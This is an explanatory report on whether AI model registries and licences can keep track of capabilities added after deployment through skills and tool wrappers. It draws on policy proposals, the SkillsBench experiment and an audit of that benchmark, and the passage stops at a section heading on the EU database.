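# Can AI registries and licences work when capabilities are added cheaply after deployment?

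## What do AI registries, inventories and licences record, and what are they for?

An AI registry is an official list of AI models, the organisations that develop them, or the systems and agents that run on them, with facts about each. China announced a national registry of certain algorithms in 2021, and proposals to register large models followed in the United States in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. The idea comes from the lists governments already keep of companies, medicines, medical devices, pesticides and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Governments use those lists to find who is responsible when something goes wrong.

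Unlike a medicine on such a list, an AI system may change after it is listed, because anyone who runs one can extend it with a page of instructions or a small program, at almost no cost and usually without telling anyone. Whether an official list of AI systems can still work despite such changes depends a good deal on its purpose.

### The model and what people attach to it

A base model is the trained model before anyone connects instructions, tools or other software to it. A harness is the software that runs the model as an agent and gives it files, tools and instructions. A skill is a folder with a plain-text instruction file, and sometimes scripts, that the agent reads when a task requires it. A tool wrapper is a small program that lets the model operate another service or program. An addition is any skill, tool wrapper, prompt or similar extension that someone attaches to a system after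 deployment without retraining the model.

Suppose a freight company rents a base model and runs it in a harness to answer customers' questions. One afternoon a clerk writes a page on how to complete customs declarations, and a colleague writes a wrapper for the booking system. The assistant now files declarations and books cargo space. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, have not changed, and the model's developer may not know about the additions.

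### Lists, messages and permissions

A registry is an authority's list of other people's models or systems. An inventory is an organisation's list of the AI or software it uses itself, such as the lists of AI uses that US federal agencies compile. Notification requires a developer to tell an authority about an event, such as a training run above a certain size, but not to wait for an answer. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it. As the research group Convergence Analysis points out in its 2024 review of AI regulation, programmers also use "model registry" to mean something different, a private database of their own trained models.

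The most important distinction here is between registration and licensing. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by eleven scholars, most of them at Stanford, describes registration as close to ticking a box. It lets the government learn who is doing what and respond when harm occurs. Under licensing, an authority reviews and deliberates before anyone may start. American arms makers, for example, must register with the State Department, which tells the government who is in the business but gives them no right to export anything. They must generally register before they can get an export licence.

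Some registries work as licences in practice. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, "registers" pesticides only after weighing costs against benefits. A registry of AI models could also become a licensing system if the law bans unregistered models and the registrar may refuse an entry.

### Two designs for a registry

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) made an early call for a registry of large models in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They objected that governments knew about generative AI only what companies chose to disclose. They proposed a threshold based on size and capabilities, near or slightly above the level of GPT-4. Developers of models above it would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government, but would keep the model and its data files. It would be unlawful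 to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration. Developers that filed deceptive information would face penalties including, at a minimum, removal from the registry.

The three authors did not insist on any other substantive requirement, though they called registration "an important foundational step" wherever the public later wanted licensing. They observed that the capabilities of these models depend partly on unpredictable interactions with the people and organisations using them. This fits poorly with the rest of the scheme, because a developer filling in a form can list the capabilities it knows of, but by their account some others will appear only in use.

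McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea out at length. Hadfield is one of the four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. In their example of an entry rule, a developer must register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic);
- training used at least 10¹⁴ tokens, the word-sized or smaller pieces into which developers cut their data;
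- the model uses at least 10¹² active parameters while running;
- training used at least 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general figure, and the model either trained mainly on data from a high-risk field or has demonstrably lowered the barrier to entry there. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cybersecurity, and autonomous replication and self-improvement.

The authors chose the numbers to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation. They would rather have tested capabilities directly, but they judged the tests of the time inadequate, so they used size, data and computation as stand-ins.

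Under the registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues, a developer registers a model before deploying it publicly. The entry gives the organisation's legal identity and contact details, the number of parameters, the computation used in training (including any later retraining or fine-tuning), the amount and types of training data, a high-level description of the architecture, and whether outsiders can obtain the weights. It also covers security measures, the results of any evaluations the developer ran, a short plain-language description of what the model does, and how the developer will monitor the model after release. McKernon and colleagues left out licensing and mandatory safety standards because they considered the relevant tests and best practices still immature.

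Enforcement would rely mainly on customers. A business that uses a model above the threshold would have to verify that the model is registered, or pay a fine. To make this easy, the registrar would publish a searchable list with a unique identifier for each model and issue digital certificates like those used to authenticate websites. The rule is expected to affect mainly business customers, such as makers of phones or search engines, and the proposal treats prosecuting every individual user as a waste of public money. Developers who fail to register would pay a share of annual turnover or a daily fine.

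To handle models that change after registration, the proposal lets a developer group similar versions into a "family" and maintain full details only for the most capable member along each measurable dimension: size, training computation, amount of training data, and specific dangerous capabilities. A new version needs a complete entry if it exceeds the family's best by a set margin (the suggested figure is 20%). Otherwise the developer reports only its name. Twice a year the developer confirms or corrects the entry, and a model deployed more than two years after the original registration starts a new family.

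Under this rule, if a registered model was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a successor trained with more than 3.6 × 10²⁶ needs a full new entry, while one trained with 3.3 × 10²⁶ needs only a name. If the freight company adds its customs instructions and booking wrapper to the original model, the parameters, training data and training computation don't change. Only the measure of dangerous capabilities could detect an addition, and only if somebody reran an evaluation with the addition in place. McKernon and colleagues noted that reliable evaluations of this sort did not yet exist. The updating duties also all fall on the developer, and the freight company has not made a new version of the model. The developer could truthfully confirm its entry in January and again in July while thousands of customers ran very different systems on the same model.

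### A licence for the most capable models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses a stronger tool alongside registration and reporting: requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely. Its 24 authors, again including Hadfield, came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. A developer would get and keep the licence by demonstrating compliance with safety standards. A second licence might cover development, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally long before the public sees them.

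Under the proposal, licensing would be warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and could be excessive for the models of 2023. Safety standards, evaluation methods and expert regulators would need to be in place first. The proposal also warns that regulation can strengthen incumbents.

They did anticipate the problem of additions, which they counted among "post-deployment enhancements", a wider category that also includes fine-tuning (retraining the model on new data). Their examples included telling a model to reason step by step, giving it a calculator or a search engine, having one model search for better prompts for another, and building the model into a larger program. They compared the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available.

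They proposed assessing risk with a margin. A model would be exempt from special restrictions only if severe harm remained extremely unlikely "even assuming substantial post-deployment enhancements". If the assessors could not tell, the developer would restrict transfers of the weights and watch closely for perhaps twelve months. After release, developers would track how customers build on their models, repeat a lighter risk assessment about every three months, and keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice.

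This reply is serious, but it depends on two conditions. First, the margin must be wide enough, and nobody can judge that without knowing how much additions contribute. Second, the developer must still control access for withdrawal to work, because weights that others have already downloaded can't be recalled. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this and advised against releasing the weights of such models until doing so appeared sufficiently safe.

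### Doubts about both, and what defenders can say

The most direct criticism of registration on this point comes from Guha and colleagues, including Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the 2023 call for a registry. They point out that prompting techniques and connections to other software can improve a model substantially, so a regulator may find that a model falls below a capability threshold and later discover that one of these additions lifts it over. Thresholds based on training computation avoid this problem because such additions use none, but they don't measure capability, and better algorithms keep producing small models that do what large ones used to.

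Their other objections concern administration. When they wrote, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than 120,000, and registering even a small fraction of these could overwhelm a registrar. Companies also redesign products to stay below thresholds, as the chipmaker Nvidia did when it built slower chips to comply with US export rules. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief on the same research, adds that a developer might train several models below a threshold and combine their outputs. Registrants may also fail to comply. In one sample of clinical trials, almost 55% broke federal reporting rules despite potential penalties of thousands of dollars a day, and officials avoided punishing anyone.

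Licensing has all of these difficulties, and it also requires an authority to decide when an update is substantial enough to require a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration has explored a partial solution for medical devices that contain AI, in which the initial approval also covers certain limited updates planned in advance. This suits a device with one job, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of jobs, so its developer can hardly plan for a customs clerk's page of instructions.

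Defenders of a registry can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a register of developers and models does not have to rank anything by danger. McKernon and colleagues asked for mostly existing information and expected to revise their thresholds continually. Among the critics, Guha and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events, meaning harms and near-harms that AI causes in use, and grant that registration could supply the names and identifiers such a system needs. They doubt that a regulator can draw up criteria that track risk. That doubt matters little if the registry is only a directory, but it is a serious objection to using the registry to decide which models are safe to release.

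### Four purposes

The proposals run together at least four aims, and each needs something different from the entry.

One purpose of a registry is to find the responsible party. In company registration, for example, a company names an agent to accept legal papers, so that anyone with a claim knows where to send them. For this purpose, an AI registry entry needs a correct name, an address and a way to match the model to its developer, but it doesn't need to describe the model's capabilities.

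Blocking dangerous capabilities before release, the purpose of the licence Anderljung and colleagues describe, is far more demanding. The authority has to predict what the model will do when unknown users combine it with tools that may not exist yet.

Hadfield and colleagues mainly wanted government to know what AI exists. That could mean knowing which large models exist and who trained them, which a short list can show. It could also mean knowing what AI systems in use across the economy can do, but a list of base models shows that only if the base models determine what those systems can do.

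The fourth aim is to trace incidents. A regulator who receives five reports of harm needs to know whether they concern one system or several, and which of those systems are still in use. Guha and colleagues describe registration as a schema for sorting such reports. The identifiers have to be specific enough to identify the part of the system that failed.

### The argument from cheap additions

The case against registries can now be put as four premises:

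1. A registry entry describes the system as it stood when the developer registered it.
2. Cheap additions materially change what the system can do.
3. The registrar does not see the additions.
4. Nobody able to report them has a reason to.

If all four hold, the entry describes the system less and less accurately, and nothing corrects it. To conclude that the registry is useless, the critic must also show that its purpose requires an accurate record of what the system can do now. The four purposes differ in whether they require one.

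Out-of-date entries are the least serious of these problems, because every register describes the past and regular updates limit the error for any fact the developer knows. When a customer writes a new skill for a system, the developer's name and address stay accurate, but the description of the system's capabilities may not. An old description of capabilities gives the government a less accurate picture of what exists, and it weakens a licence whose holder must keep meeting safety standards.

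If additions materially change a system, they do most to undermine the blocking of dangerous capabilities, because the authority based its decision on evidence about the system before the additions. The seriousness of the problem depends on how much additions increase a model's capabilities, which experiments would have to measure. A safety margin can cover a small increase, but if the increase is large, the authority must either refuse many models that would have been harmless or approve some that will become dangerous.

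Capabilities added after deployment also undermine registry purposes that look safe, such as finding the responsible party, counting existing models and tracing incidents. A model just under the registration threshold may, with good additions, perform like one well above it and still have no entry, so a regulator would find no record of it. A lower threshold would help, but it would bring the flood of registrations that Guha and colleagues fear.

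Registrars don't see capabilities added after deployment, which mostly threatens two uses of a registry, knowing what systems exist and tracing incidents. If one faulty skill circulates among companies that use three different base models and causes the same harm at each, an investigator who files reports by base model sees three unrelated problems. If one base model has a hundred different skills attached and two are harmful, the reports accumulate under the model, and the investigator goes to its developer, who may have done nothing wrong. The registry still gives the investigator someone to contact, and the developer may have records that help trace the cause. Because of these problems, some proposals would list agents or the additions themselves.

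The remaining option is for someone involved to report the additions. The base model's developer may see some of them pass through its servers, but it sees none when customers run downloaded weights on their own machines. The author of a published skill does not know who uses it. The company that deploys the system is best placed to know, but reporting takes time and may bring new duties, and McKernon and colleagues give the same two reasons why developers avoid registering. Their rule for customers does not help here, because it requires the freight company only to check the model's identifier, not to tell the registrar about the customs instructions.

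If nobody reports, the errors in the government's information and the confusion in tracing incidents persist, and a licensing authority loses the warning that would prompt it to look at a model again. The lack of a reason to report is the premise that law can most easily change, since a legislature can create a duty, a penalty or a reward. The evidence on whether that works is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register, but the clinical trials are evidence against it. A clerk who has written a page about customs forms may also not suspect that there is anything to report, whereas hedge funds and drug companies know that they are running a fund or a trial.

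## How much can text instructions and tool wrappers add to a deployed system?

The case against registries depends on cheap additions materially changing what a system can do. The safety margin that Anderljung and colleagues proposed has to cover whatever those additions contribute. In 2026, researchers measured the effect of skills on professional work at a large scale for the first time.

### How an agent uses a skill

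Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December, so the same skill folder can work in agents from different companies. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in the folder, called SKILL.md. The file begins with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. After that, the author can write whatever helps, and can also add scripts, reference documents and templates to the folder.

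The freight company's customs page might look like this:

```
---
name: customs-declaration
description: Fills in export customs declarations. Use when a
  customer asks for a declaration or sends a commercial invoice.
---
1. Read the invoice. Note the goods, weight, value and destination.
2. Find each item in references/commodity-codes.csv. If two codes
   fit, ask the customer what the item is for.
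3. Run scripts/check_totals.py to compare the items with the total.
4. Fill in assets/declaration.docx and show it to a clerk.
```

When the agent starts, the harness copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. This uses about 100 tokens per skill. If a customer then sends an invoice, the model matches the task to the skill's description and issues a command to open SKILL.md. The harness runs the command and adds the four steps to the model's input. The list of commodity codes enters the input only when the agent reaches step 2 and opens that file. At step 3, the harness runs the script and gives the model the output.

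Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes the same sequence for a skill that fills in PDF forms. The agent reads the main file, then a second file about forms. It can also run a ready-made Python script to list the PDF's fields without reading either the script or the PDF. A skill can therefore hold far more material than a model could take in at once.

If the freight company rents its model over the internet, the customs instructions reach the developer as ordinary text within a request.

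### How a tool wrapper passes on a request

Many tool wrappers follow the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI applications to other programs. The protocol's *Architecture overview* illustrates it with a weather service. The application, here the harness, requests a list of tools from the wrapper. The wrapper returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs. The weather tool needs a location and accepts a choice of units. The application then makes the list available to the model.

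When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model produces a short structured request with the tool's name and the location, rather than contacting the weather service itself. According to an earlier version of the same Model Context Protocol page, the application intercepts the request, routes it to the right wrapper and returns the result, in this example 68°F and partly cloudy, to the model as part of the conversation. Requests to the freight company's booking wrapper follow the same steps, but they reserve space on a ship.

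The list of tools can also change while the system is running. A wrapper may run on the user's own machine, or it may serve many customers from another company's servers, in which case that company can add a tool at any time. The protocol includes a message that announces such changes to applications that have asked for it. In the weather example, an application may reuse the list for five minutes before fetching it again. A registry entry that listed a system's tools correctly could therefore be wrong later the same day, even if the freight company had changed nothing.

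*SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the two kinds of addition as tools and skills. A tool performs one operation through a fixed interface, while a skill specifies when to start, which steps to take in which order and when to stop, and may call several tools. The freight company needs both, because its wrapper gives the assistant access to the booking system and its customs page supplies a procedure.

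### Two million public skills

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted 2,014,000 public skills in spring 2026, most of them on marketplaces and about 235,000 on GitHub and similar sources. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the true number is probably somewhat lower. Their previous count, in January 2026, found 37,000. Some of the increase may come from wider searching, but the dated records also show very fast growth, with 33,692 new skills on 7 April alone.

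Most of these skills are small. Li and colleagues managed to copy about 767,000 of the folders, and 60% of those contained a single file. The median instruction file had about 1,200 tokens, roughly two pages of text. The count excludes private skills like the freight company's.

Skills can be numerous without adding much. Li and colleagues rated the quality of public skills on a twelve-point scale, and the average was 6.2. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack that put nearly 1,200 malicious skills on one marketplace. Li and colleagues also ran an experiment to measure how much good skills add.

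### The SkillsBench experiment

SkillsBench consists of 87 tasks in eight fields, which the organisers selected from 400 submissions by 142 contributors. By their estimates, a specialist working without AI would need more than an hour for 81 tasks and more than four hours for 28. Each task runs in a container, an isolated computing environment with fixed files and software. When the agent finishes, a program runs fixed tests on its work, and the agent passes the task only if the work passes every test.

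Li and colleagues ran every task under two conditions that differed only in whether the container included a folder of skills. The task instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to find them through the usual descriptions. Each skill had to cover a class of problems, and reviewers rejected any skill that contained the answer to the particular task, such as an expected output or a special number.

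The experiment covered 18 configurations, each a pairing of a model with a harness. Fifteen used OpenHands, an open-source harness, and three used harnesses made by model developers (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI). Each configuration attempted each task three times under each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs.

Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 configurations improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for GLM 5.1, made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

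Raw points can make a strong system look as if it benefits less than it does, because it has fewer failures left to fix. Li and colleagues therefore also calculated a normalised gain, the share of the remaining room for improvement that skills closed:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) ÷ (1 − pass rate without)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in OpenHands, passed 51.5% of the time without skills and 67.3% with them. Its normalised gain, the share of the gap between its original score and a perfect one that skills closed, was (67.3 − 51.5) ÷ (100 − 51.5), or about 32.6%. GLM 5.1 went from 32.7% to 58.4%, a normalised gain of about 38%. GLM's gain was 63% larger than GPT-5.5's in percentage points, but only about 17% larger by the normalised measure. The average normalised gain over all 18 configurations was 25.5%.

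The gains also differed by field:

| Field | Gain (points) | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
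| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training data, and least with work that the training data already covers well. The low figures for software and mathematics fit this explanation, though some fields have so few tasks that a couple of unusual ones could change the average a lot.

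Gains from skills varied much more between individual tasks than between fields. One task asked the agent to analyse hedge funds' holdings from reports they file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. No model ever completed it without skills, but the pass rate rose to 68.5% with a skill that explained where to find the commission's data, how the reports are laid out and how to compare quarters. The ten tasks that benefited most gained 67 percentage points on average, while 13 tasks had lower pass rates with skills, by at most 7.4 points.

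A regulator would have trouble setting a safety margin from the average of these results. A 17-point margin is too large for many tasks and far too small for a task whose success rate rises from zero to two in three. Safety assessments usually concern a few specific abilities, so the large jumps on single tasks are more informative than the average for all 87.

### Short pages by people who know the work

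Tasks with more instructions did not gain more. Tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the five tasks with the longest documentation gained 0.7. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. These comparisons are between different tasks, so length may not be the cause, but they show that large gains don't require long documents.

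Agents scored lower with model-written skills than with no skills. Li and colleagues tested this on the three configurations that used a developer's own harness. An agent wrote skills for each task, using a skill that Anthropic publishes for this purpose, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills. Compared with using no skills, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 lost 8.1 points, Codex with GPT-5.5 lost 11.3, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11.5. Human-selected skills had raised the same three configurations' scores by between 18.2 and 24.8 points.

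Part of this failure came from the experiment's set-up. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one attempt, and writing the skills sometimes used up effort that the task needed. Some skills were also wrong. One, for reading vital signs from radar data, left out a cross-check that the human-selected skill included, and its limits were loose enough to let through implausible results. The experiment suggests that the gains came from knowledge that somebody else had written down, as the freight company's clerk did, though it doesn't prove that models can't write useful skills for themselves.

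The 16.6-point gain comes from tasks and skills that were selected to be favourable. Li and colleagues asked contributors for tasks that skills made significantly easier, and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also drew the skills from the top quarter of their quality scale, with an average score of 10.1 against 6.2 for public skills in general. They call this an optimistic scenario. A business that uses the first skill it finds should expect a smaller gain. The estimate is more relevant to someone who looks for a good skill to provide a particular ability, because that person makes the same kind of selection.

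### A ranking of models and a ranking of systems

A registry that records test results for base models invites the government to rank them. The OpenHands results show what skills can do to such a ranking, because the harness is the same for every model:

| Model in OpenHands | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 48.2% |
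| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4% | 54.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% |

Without skills, GLM 5.1 came eighth of the 15 models in this harness, almost 19 points behind GPT-5.5. With skills it scored 58.4%, against 51.5% for GPT-5.5 without them. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points by the formula Li and colleagues use, so the safer conclusion is that skills brought GLM level with GPT-5.5, not ahead of it. An official who saw only the models' scores without skills would still have rated these two systems far apart. When GPT-5.5 also has the skills, it leads again with 67.3%.

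Suppose, for illustration, that a law required a licence for any model that passes half of these tasks. If the authority tested the models in OpenHands without skills, only GPT-5.5 would need one. With skills, eight of the 15 would, though the seven additional models have the same weights in both tests. Any capability threshold will have this problem if several models score not far below it, and the authority can't solve it by testing the bare model more carefully.

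The choice of harness also matters. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same in OpenHands (42.1%) and Claude Code (43.0%). With the same skills, it scored 53.1% in OpenHands and 61.2% in Claude Code. A registry entry that listed the model and every skill, but not the harness, would omit a factor that changed the score by eight percentage points.

### What the audit found

Zhang and Long published an audit of the benchmark, *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, in November 2026. They compared each task's instructions, model solution, checking program and skills, and reanalysed 7,554 public runs. The runs came from an earlier, somewhat different set of results, in which the average gain was 18.7 points, compared with 16.6 in the final version.

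Zhang and Long found that on three tasks the skills contained grading rules or definitions missing from the instructions. One task asked for the distance from an earthquake to the edge of a tectonic plate, and the checker allowed an error of only 0.01 km. Zhang and Long calculated the distance in three ways and got about 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 km. Only the second figure passed. It depended on a particular map projection, which was named in the skill but not in the instructions. On another task the agent had to put formulas into a spreadsheet, but the checker read only stored results. Zhang and Long prepared two workbooks with identical formulas. The one with stored results passed all six tests and the other passed three. The third task was to count days of flooding, and the definition of a flood appeared only in the skill.

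The average gain on these tasks was 74.6 points. They make up about 4% of the paired results but about 18% of the total gain. Without them, the average gain falls from 18.7 to 16.1 points. That reduction should not be subtracted from the 16.6 points in the final version, which come from different runs. It also probably overstates the error, because the three skills include some guidance that is good practice whoever checks the result, such as recalculating a spreadsheet before saving it. Zhang and Long did not rerun the agents with corrected instructions, so nobody knows how much of the gain on these tasks would remain.

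Most of the benefit remains after the audit, including some of the most striking gains. Zhang and Long were initially suspicious of the task about hedge funds' holdings but found no evidence of a hidden grading rule in it. They did not examine every large gain as closely, and they name the two largest remaining ones as obvious candidates for further checks.

They also tested whether skills ever do harm. For each of the 83 tasks with usable data, they randomly shuffled the labels "with skills" and "without skills" many thousands of times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a statistically significant gain on 26 tasks and a significant loss on none. But they estimate that with only three attempts per condition, the benchmark would reliably detect a loss on a task only if it exceeded about 24 points, so it could have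 missed smaller losses. They also picked out the combinations of task and configuration that had seemed to do worse with skills and checked them on runs they had kept aside. These combinations still did worse by about 10 points on average, so some skills may well hurt particular systems.

They also found that the OpenHands harness comes with skills of its own. In a sample of 184 runs with skills, 155 also listed 48 skills built into the harness, and so did four of the six runs in the sample that were supposed to have none. So in the comparison between GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1, the systems without skills for the task may still have had built-in ones. A registrar who asked for test results "without additions" would face the same difficulty, because a harness may come with dozens of skills already installed.

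### Measuring additions in training compute

Percentage points on a benchmark are hard to compare with the thresholds in registration proposals, which mostly count training operations. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a conversion, the "compute-equivalent gain", which expresses an improvement as the extra training that would have had the same effect.

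To calculate the compute-equivalent gain, researchers take a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its benchmark score with the enhancement in place. They then estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The gain is C′ ÷ C. If the enhanced model matches an ordinary one trained with five times as much computation, the gain is 5.

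The measure shows how a registry based on a compute threshold can miss a capable system. McKernon and colleagues proposed registering models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is well below that threshold. With an enhancement equivalent to five times the training compute, it would perform on the relevant benchmark like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would have to register. Its training record would still correctly list 3 × 10²⁵.

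Davidson and colleagues drew on results from published papers rather than running their own experiments. Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Many of these involved some retraining, which adding a skill or a wrapper does not. Toolformer, for instance, was a small model that was retrained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. The retraining took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

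Some of the techniques needed no retraining. Showing a model a few solved examples before the question produced a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests, with smaller gains elsewhere. Telling it to reason step by step produced a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Such techniques use more compute each time the model runs, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that step-by-step reasoning uses about ten times as much as a direct answer.

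These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation and developers have since trained models to reason at length without being prompted. Davidson and colleagues also warned that each estimate was rough. They thought the one for step-by-step reasoning was too high, because the large model in the comparison had received too little training for its size, and data from other models gave much lower figures. An estimate can also be high because extra training hardly helps on that benchmark, so almost any technique looks powerful by comparison.

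The measure often can't be calculated for agents. A model without tools can't book cargo space however much it is trained, so there is no C′ to put in the formula. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead, but they had little data for it. So a regulator can't simply multiply a model's training compute by a standard factor to allow for skills and wrappers.

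### Does the base model still set the limit?

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) count additions among "non-model gains", which are improvements that don't depend on a better base model. The authors work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They describe three main kinds of non-model gains.

Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. In one case, a small model in Alibaba's Qwen series matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, after researchers had it repeatedly combine and improve its own attempts.

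Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and teams of agents. Skills and tool wrappers count as systems gain, although Goemans and colleagues also include retraining for a narrow use. Their main example is Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model tools including a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to find a previously unknown flaw in real software.

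Asset gain comes from something the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data, special hardware or a government's expertise. Goemans and colleagues say its size is very hard to estimate. They cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that special data can help as much as a thousandfold increase in training, but Davidson and colleagues called some of their own highest estimates for data implausible.

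The categories overlap in practice. A skill that contains a government laboratory's unpublished procedure would be both a systems gain, because of its form, and an asset gain, because of its content. SkillsBench seems to have measured mostly systems gain, since its agents took about as long with skills as without them, so their improvement did not come from working longer.

Goemans and colleagues write that most systems companies build on frontier models do nothing the model's developer hadn't accounted for, and that common tools and prompts no longer change the assessment of a model's safety. They are concerned about the minority of systems that go beyond what the developer found in its own tests.

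They also raise an objection to their own argument: the base model still limits what additions can achieve. Big Sleep and other famous demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. If additions can produce something dangerous only when combined with the best models, governments can concentrate on those models and ignore the additions.

SkillsBench gives the objection considerable support. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.5 came first both with and without skills. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least from skills and still failed four out of five attempts. With skills, the best and worst models in OpenHands were 47 points apart, nearly three times the average gain from skills. Knowing which base model a system uses is therefore more informative than knowing whether it has skills.

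Goemans and colleagues reply that as the capabilities anyone can obtain improve, more people become able to do something dangerous, even if the best results still require a frontier model. They want to keep controls on models and add other measures, ranging from rules for organisations to monitoring by cloud providers.

The reply is persuasive but incomplete. The OpenHands figures illustrate it, since skills increased the number of models that passed half the tasks from one to eight. But the objection has a further weakness that Goemans and colleagues don't press, which is that the best model also improved, by almost 16 points. An authority that tests a frontier model without skills therefore finds a point below the limit that the base model sets, and doesn't know how far below.

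It is uncertain whether the gap will grow. Goemans and colleagues expect simple additions to help less as models improve, and complex systems to help more. SkillsBench shows no clear pattern, since some strong models gained a lot and others gained little. Developers have also released considerably stronger models after it. A newer model's training may already cover the contents of the skill about hedge funds' reports, but even a very capable model will need someone to write down the freight company's internal rules.

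### Work tasks and dangerous capabilities

A gain of 16.6 points on SkillsBench, or of 18.9 points on its cybersecurity tasks, does not show how much a skill raises the risk from a model. The benchmark tested whether agents could do work such as filling in spreadsheets, analysing floods and scheduling factory machines. It did not test whether skills help anyone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and even its cybersecurity tasks include defensive work such as detecting intrusions.

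The benchmark's results don't show whether the effect on dangerous tasks would be smaller or larger. It could be smaller because developers train models to refuse some requests, and a page of instructions doesn't provide laboratory equipment or practical experience. It could be larger because some dangerous work may involve specialised procedures that are rare in the training data, which is where Li and colleagues found the greatest benefits.

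The experiment with self-written skills suggests one limit. If the useful knowledge has to come from outside the model, someone must have it before they can write it into a skill, and a person who knows how to do something dangerous is already a risk without AI. But a skill is a text file, so one expert's page can reach thousands of people who could not have written it. Goemans and colleagues make this point about the software built around models, which spreads freely once people know how to build it, unlike the weights of a proprietary model.

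A government institute could use the design of SkillsBench to measure how much skills and tools add to dangerous capabilities. It would run each of its existing tests of those capabilities twice, with and without the best skills and tools that its own experts can produce, and compare the results. Goemans and colleagues call for research of this kind, on how far such gains move a system towards dangerous thresholds. Until someone does this, a licensing authority has to choose a safety margin for these gains without a measurement of their size.

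## Do current registration laws notice such additions?

Adding a capability creates a duty to register only if it meets the law's trigger for registration. Legislators have mostly used four triggers: the system's purpose, the amount of computation used to train the model, the developer's revenue, and whether the public can use the service. Two examples show how much the choice of trigger matters.

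The freight company's personnel manager adds a skill that tells the office's general assistant how to read job applications and rank the applicants. Someone else downloads an open-weight model and adds a skill for testing the security of computer networks. Neither retrains a model or sells anything.

| Regime | Who files | What triggers the duty | What calls for a new filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | The provider; public bodies also register their use | A purpose on the AI Act's list | A new listed purpose, or a substantial modification |
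| EU notification of the largest models | The model's provider | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | A new model over the threshold; by guideline, retraining with more than a third of the original computation |
| US state laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Developers of the largest models | Training computation, with revenue for the heavier duties | In California, a new or substantially modified frontier model |
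| China's filings | Operators of certain public services | The service's capacity to influence opinion or mobilise people | A change in the filed details |

### The EU database and its list of purposes

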